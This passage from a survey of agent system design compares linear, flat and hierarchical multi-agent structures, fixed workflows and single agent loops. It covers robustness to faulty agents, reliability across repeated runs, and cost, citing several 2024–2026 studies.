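| Structure | Systems | How work moves | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | One way, from role to role | 23.7 |
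| Flat | Camel, SPP | Back and forth between equals | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | Between workers, with another agent above them | 5.5 |

The losses are points on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over four tasks: writing short Python functions, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating ambiguous sentences and judging which of two chatbot answers is better. The faulty agent was one that did the main work, such as MetaGPT's Engineer. In one version, a language model rewrote the faulty agent's instructions to make that agent produce subtle errors. In the other, a program replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences in each of the agent's messages with wrong ones. The other agents were not told about the fault.

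The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old. The linear order did visible harm only when an agent was faulty. Without a faulty agent, the three structures scored almost the same, at 61.4, 60.9 and 60.4 points.

Once something went wrong, the hierarchical systems had the advantage of redundancy, which has little to do with the order of steps. In MAD, two agents debate and a judge decides, so if one debater is faulty, the judge can still choose the other's sound answer. MetaGPT, by contrast, has only one Engineer. Huang and colleagues credit the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same answer. A linear pipeline can have this kind of redundancy too. MAKER, which solved the million-step puzzle, collects several votes at each step before moving on.

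The results for single systems also fit the three structures less neatly than the averages do. This table shows scores on the Python task with GPT-3.5 when the program altered the messages:

| System | Structure | No errors | Errors in logic | Errors in syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
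| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

Logic errors lowered the scores of MetaGPT and AgentVerse by the same 23.2 points, although MetaGPT is linear and AgentVerse is hierarchical, and lowered the scores of both flat systems by more than 30. Syntax errors lowered Self-collaboration's score by less than one point because it runs the code through a compiler, which rejects them. On the other three tasks, MetaGPT was the only linear system and Camel the only flat one, so the averages for linear and flat systems depend heavily on those two designs.

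Results were similar with a newer model, Llama 3.1 70B. Rewriting the instructions lowered the linear systems' performance by 61.9 points, the flat systems' by 37.8 and the hierarchical systems' by 9.2. When the program altered the messages instead, the flat systems lost 40.2 points, the linear ones 35.1 and the hierarchical ones 20.5. The hierarchical advantage is thus fairly stable, while the gap between linear and flat systems depends on the kind of fault.

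The position of the faulty agent mattered a little. MetaGPT scored 26.8 on the Python task with a faulty Engineer and 22.0 with a faulty Product Manager, whose requirements all the later roles use. The difference is about eight of 164 problems.

### Adding repair to a linear system

The linear order is probably not the main problem, because checks alone recovered most of the lost performance in one linear system. Huang and colleagues gave Self-collaboration an inspector, an extra agent that reads and corrects every message before the next agent receives it. Rewritten instructions had lowered the system's score on the Python task from 76.2 to 43.3, and the inspector raised it to 74.4. When the other agents could also challenge what they received, the score reached 75.0, which recovers 96 percent of the loss.

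In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all of the loss by adding a final repair stage to a linear code-writing pipeline.

A late repair can work when the finished output still allows a full check. For example, a short programming task specifies what a function must do, and whether the function does it depends only on the code. The repair stage can fix a mistake without tracing it to the step that introduced it, and it has only one function to correct.

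A financial report can't be checked this way, because a reader can't tell from the text alone that the cost figure is wrong. (The end check in the Boeing experiment failed for a simpler reason, since no stage followed it to make corrections.) A large program falls in between. Its tests may reveal a fault, but repairing a design fault may affect dozens of files.

### Teams of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent loop with four kinds of team. The latest version of their paper covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and one of six benchmarks. The models include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The teams work as follows:

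- Independent agents work in parallel without communicating, and a program joins their outputs at the end.
- In a centralized team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but its workers can also talk to one another.

| Arrangement | Success, all benchmarks | Success, sequential planning | Error amplification | Turns per task |
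|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 56.8% | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.0% | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 33.2% | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 28.2% | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 34.6% | 5.1 | 44.3 |

In the latest paper, the amplification of 17.2 measures the extra work that coordination failures cause, which the researchers estimate from the tokens in the records of each run. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary of an earlier version, described it as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent agents failed 63.0 percent of the time and the single agent 53.4 percent, a ratio of 1.18. For centralized teams, the ratio is 1.01. When Kim and colleagues tried to predict success from all their measurements together, error amplification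 had no detectable effect of its own.

Independent agents don't read one another's output, so one can't build on another's mistake the way a later stage in a pipeline can. None of the five arrangements is a fixed linear pipeline, so the figure of 17.2 doesn't measure how errors grow in one.

The result for sequential planning is more relevant. The benchmark for it has agents craft objects in Minecraft, where each move depends on the one before. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than the single agent. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe was instant and all of them could see the inventory. A fixed pipeline can waste effort in the same way if its designer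 splits a task that one agent could easily do alone.

In financial analysis, by contrast, a centralized team succeeded 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 34.9 percent for the single agent. One agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations. Teams therefore did well when the parts of the task didn't depend on one another.

All the arrangements had the same total token budget, so messages between agents left fewer tokens for the task itself. This makes the comparison fair in token use, but a team with a larger budget might lose less on sequential work. Two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so each of their results is uncertain by about 20 percentage points.

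Kim and colleagues built a formula to predict how well a configuration performs. It explained about 37 percent of the variation in results on configurations not used to fit it (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36 percent. The earlier version, with 180 configurations and four benchmarks, had reported an R² of 0.513. The full formula correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out configurations, but these came from the same benchmarks as the rest.

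Their most robust finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of a benchmark's tasks. METR's time horizons show that a single agent can now complete much longer tasks than it could then, so the case for splitting work among several agents has probably weakened.

### Agentless and the early agent loops

Fixed pipelines had an early success in software repair. In 2024 Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues introduced Agentless, which *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes as a predefined sequence of localization, repair and validation. The system finds the code that is probably responsible for a bug, writes a repair and tests it, and the model never chooses the next step.

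In figures that Guo and colleagues collected, Agentless, a fixed pipeline, solved 38.8 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with GPT-4o. SWE-agent, an early agent loop, solved 23.2 percent with the same model. AutoCodeRover, which gave the model special tools for searching code, solved 38.4 percent, so better tools could bring an agent almost level with the fixed pipeline. Guo and colleagues caution that such results do not always come from matching settings.

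The arrangement also affects which problems a model solves. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five systems on 300 software problems, all with GPT-4o. The best system solved 147, but 184 were solved by at least one of the five. Some of the extra 37 may be due to luck, because five runs of the same system would also solve more problems in total than any one run. Still, a failure in one arrangement does not prove that the model cannot solve the problem.

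According to *Kimi-Dev* (2025), Agentless works poorly on problems that need several rounds of small changes. An agent can make those changes, but it has to explore, reason and use tools over tens or hundreds of steps while its context grows. Agentless's fixed sequence can still help to train such an agent, because it divides the work into skills that a model can practise separately. *Kimi-Dev* reports that this practice made later training as an agent more stable and efficient, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also found that training in the Agentless framework improved a model's results as an agent.

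### The same model in both arrangements

A fairer comparison gives the same model and tools to both arrangements. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, did this on 19 tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1. In the fixed workflow, a program called the tools in an order that the researchers had worked out on practice examples. In the agent loop, the model chose the order. They conclude that fixed workflows are generally cheaper and more accurate, but the results vary greatly, as these six tasks show:

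| Task | Fixed workflow | Agent loop | One call, no tools | Cost of 100 tasks, workflow | Cost of 100 tasks, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out dates | 84% | 93% | 52% | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Recognising shapes | 30% | 35% | 53% | $0.63 | $2.40 |
| Reading a small table | 63% | 72% | 93% | $0.21 | $0.54 |
| Judging sports statements | 87% | 88% | 65% | $0.13 | $0.29 |
| Financial questions | 75% | 32% | 62% | $0.12 | $0.95 |
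| Medical records | 87% | 69% | 0% | $0.64 | $0.65 |

The loop was more accurate on the first four tasks, which are short reasoning puzzles, and the workflow was more accurate on the financial and medical tasks. On two of the puzzles, a single call without tools was more accurate than both, so dividing the work reduced accuracy. Part of the workflow's advantage came from the researchers, who understood the task and had chosen a good order for the steps beforehand.

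Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, found a larger advantage for structure. The task was to turn a request in English, such as tracing how a user's input reaches a database, into a query for Joern, a program that analyses code. Narasimhan compared three ways of doing this with Qwen 2.5 72B:

- The model wrote the query itself, which gave the right result in 43.3 percent of trials.
- The model filled in a form with fixed fields, and an ordinary program turned the form into a query. This succeeded in 58.3 percent.
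- An agent chose among five analysis tools for up to ten steps. This succeeded in 25.0 percent and used about eight times as many tokens.

The ranking was the same with two smaller models, but the form beat direct writing by only 3 to 5 points because these models often filled it in incorrectly. Narasimhan attributes the agent's weakness partly to errors that compound over several tool calls.

The test has only 20 tasks, each run three times, and the models date from 2024. The program behind the form already covered every type of query in the test, so a designer had solved much of the problem in advance. The test also compared the agent's text report with the exact output of a correct query, which may have marked some correct answers wrong. The form usually needed only one model call, so the experiment shows the benefit of limiting what a model can write, but much less about whether a long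 sequence of steps should allow earlier ones to be revised. Narasimhan limits the claim to fields with a formal structure and expects an agent's freedom to be useful in exploratory work.

With recent models, the agent loop can clearly outperform a workflow. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models steer a simulated robot through buildings by following written directions. In the agent loop, the model decided when to look through one camera, move forward, turn or stop. With Claude Opus 5.5, the loop reached the goal on 82.3 percent of 100 routes. Two workflows that researchers had designed for such tasks reached 65 and 69 percent with the same model.

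Another test in the same paper suggests that weaker models benefit more from imposed structure. A separate program proposed places to walk to, and the model had to choose one instead of steering freely. This raised GPT-5.5 from 46 to 67 percent and the very small Qwen3.5-4B from 5 to 43 percent, but Claude Opus 5.5 hardly changed. The proposals helped Opus more when they were optional. When it could choose between them and free steering, it reached 85.7 percent, with 41 percent fewer model calls.

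*OOPMAS* (2026) reports another case in which the better arrangement depends on the model. It compares AFlow, which searches for one workflow and uses it for every question, with a system that writes new agents and a new workflow for each question. With GPT-5-nano, the single workflow answered 65.4 percent of questions correctly and the custom workflows 51.0 percent, because the small model wrote unreliable code. With GPT-5.2, the custom workflows reached 92.4 percent, about 27 points more than the single workflow. Both systems write their workflows in advance, so the comparison tests the effect of fitting the plan to the question but not of revising it along the way.

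AgentOrch, the comparison of business procedures described earlier, also found that working step by step did better, but in that study the model had to write the fixed version itself.

In some tasks, the choice of arrangement makes little difference to the output. Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, used a small model to list the datasets mentioned in up to 50 research papers. A fixed workflow produced 158 records. Two agents that reviewed their results and retried produced 165 and 168, but nobody checked how many of the records were right. The workflow and the first agent agreed on 136 records, and each produced some that the other did not. For a paper about mathematical theory, the agent found no datasets, retried twice with a wider search and still found none, possibly because the paper had none.

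### Replacing a coded sequence at AgentX

In *Advancing Model Research in AgentX*, Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe from experience what it is like to maintain a pipeline as its tasks change, which benchmarks don't show. Their system, AgentX-Model, improves the recommendation models that online businesses use. One agent reads research papers and the results of earlier experiments, then proposes the next experiment, and a second agent carries it out.

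The first version of the proposing agent followed a sequence of reading, checking and repair that engineers had written in code. For new papers and business models, the engineers often had to add another branch to the code to decide what to read or repair. They eventually let the agent make these decisions itself. The surrounding software still controlled permissions, budgets, output checks and delivery, and an independent reviewing agent still had to approve every proposal.

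The change brought new problems. The agent could keep reading without settling on an idea, fill its context with unneeded material, or restart a broad investigation after a small comment from the reviewer. In response, the builders restored some order by requiring the agent to submit a complete proposal first and then fix only the issue that blocks its approval.

Yang and colleagues do not compare the quality of proposals before and after the change, so their account is evidence about maintenance rather than quality. Over ten days, the new version delivered 262 proposals in 886 attempts, because the agent is allowed to drop an idea it can't support. In one case, the reviewer noticed that a draft that had passed the automatic checks would have corrected the wrong prediction.

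The system uses a simple, fixed rotation to decide which type of experiment comes next. When the researchers replayed past experiments with more adaptive schedules, these did not consistently do better. Flexibility seems to have helped in choosing what to read and how to respond to it, but not in choosing the type of experiment.

### Consistency from run to run

An average success rate can hide how unpredictable a system is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts. Consistency means that repeated runs give similar results. Robustness means that small changes in conditions do little harm. Predictability means that it is possible to recognise when a failure is likely, and safety concerns how severe failures are.

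Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 percent of its runs on a task, and the runs are independent. In five runs,

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%

P(five successes) = 0.8⁵ = 33%

The same agent can seem almost perfect to a user who picks the best of five results and usually fail a company that needs every run to succeed. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary by Princeton researchers, reports a large gap between these two measures for every model tested. Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

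The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in varying order. A fixed pipeline removes this variation because its stages always run in the same sequence, though what the model writes at each stage can still vary. The tests did not include fixed pipelines, so they don't measure how much consistency a fixed order would add.

### Cost and repetition

Whether a fixed sequence is cheaper depends mainly on how often it runs. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) describes a method in which an agent first carries out a recurring task, and a compiler then turns the records of its runs into a fixed program. On new cases of the task, the program made 1.0 model call per run and took a median of 0.6 seconds, compared with 10.1 calls and 46 seconds for the agent.

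The agent is still cheaper for a task that rarely recurs, because the records and the compilation cost money. If the preparation costs F, and a run costs a with the agent and w with the workflow, the workflow becomes cheaper after

N = F / (a − w) runs

For illustration, if preparation costs $20, an agent run $0.50 and a workflow run $0.05, N is about 44 runs. A workflow that breaks the next time a website changes may never run that many times.

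*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared an agent with a conventional script for fetching reports from a healthcare website. They were equally reliable, but the agent cost $0.187 per report, about six times the script's $0.030. However, the website stayed stable during the test, and an agent's main advantage should appear when the pages change.

A single agent loop can also cost less than a multi-agent workflow. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) reports two runs with Claude Opus 5, one using each arrangement, that settled the same files. The loop cost about 40 percent as much as the workflow and took about the same time per file. One pair of runs is weak evidence, but most of the other loop runs also cost less than the workflow runs.

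### Matching the arrangement to the task

| Feature of the task | Arrangement it favours | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| The steps are known and recur many times | Fixed pipeline | Low per run, after the cost of preparation |
| The output has a narrow, formal structure | A form for the model to fill in, with a program to process it | Often one model call |
| The model is weak for the task | Fixed pipeline or a limited set of choices | Low, but people must design the structure |
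| Each result determines what to do next | Single agent loop | Higher and harder to predict |
| The parts do not depend on one another | Several agents under a lead agent | Several times as many turns as one agent |
| The finished output allows a full check | Fixed pipeline with a final repair stage | One or two extra calls |
| A check needs sources that the output omits | Gates that receive the sources, or an agent that can reopen them | Rises with the number of facts to check |

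Real tasks often have several of these features, and an arrangement can combine an agent loop with a fixed sequence to suit them. The history of the bicycle-parts firm needs an open-ended search at the start, because nobody knows in advance which sources exist or whether they agree. An agent loop could handle the research and the outline together, and return to the firm's web page whenever a date looked doubtful. The later steps, such as formatting the text, checking each date against its source and asking a person to approve publication, are the same for every firm. A fixed sequence can carry them out at a predictable cost, as long as the history goes back to the agent when a date check fails.
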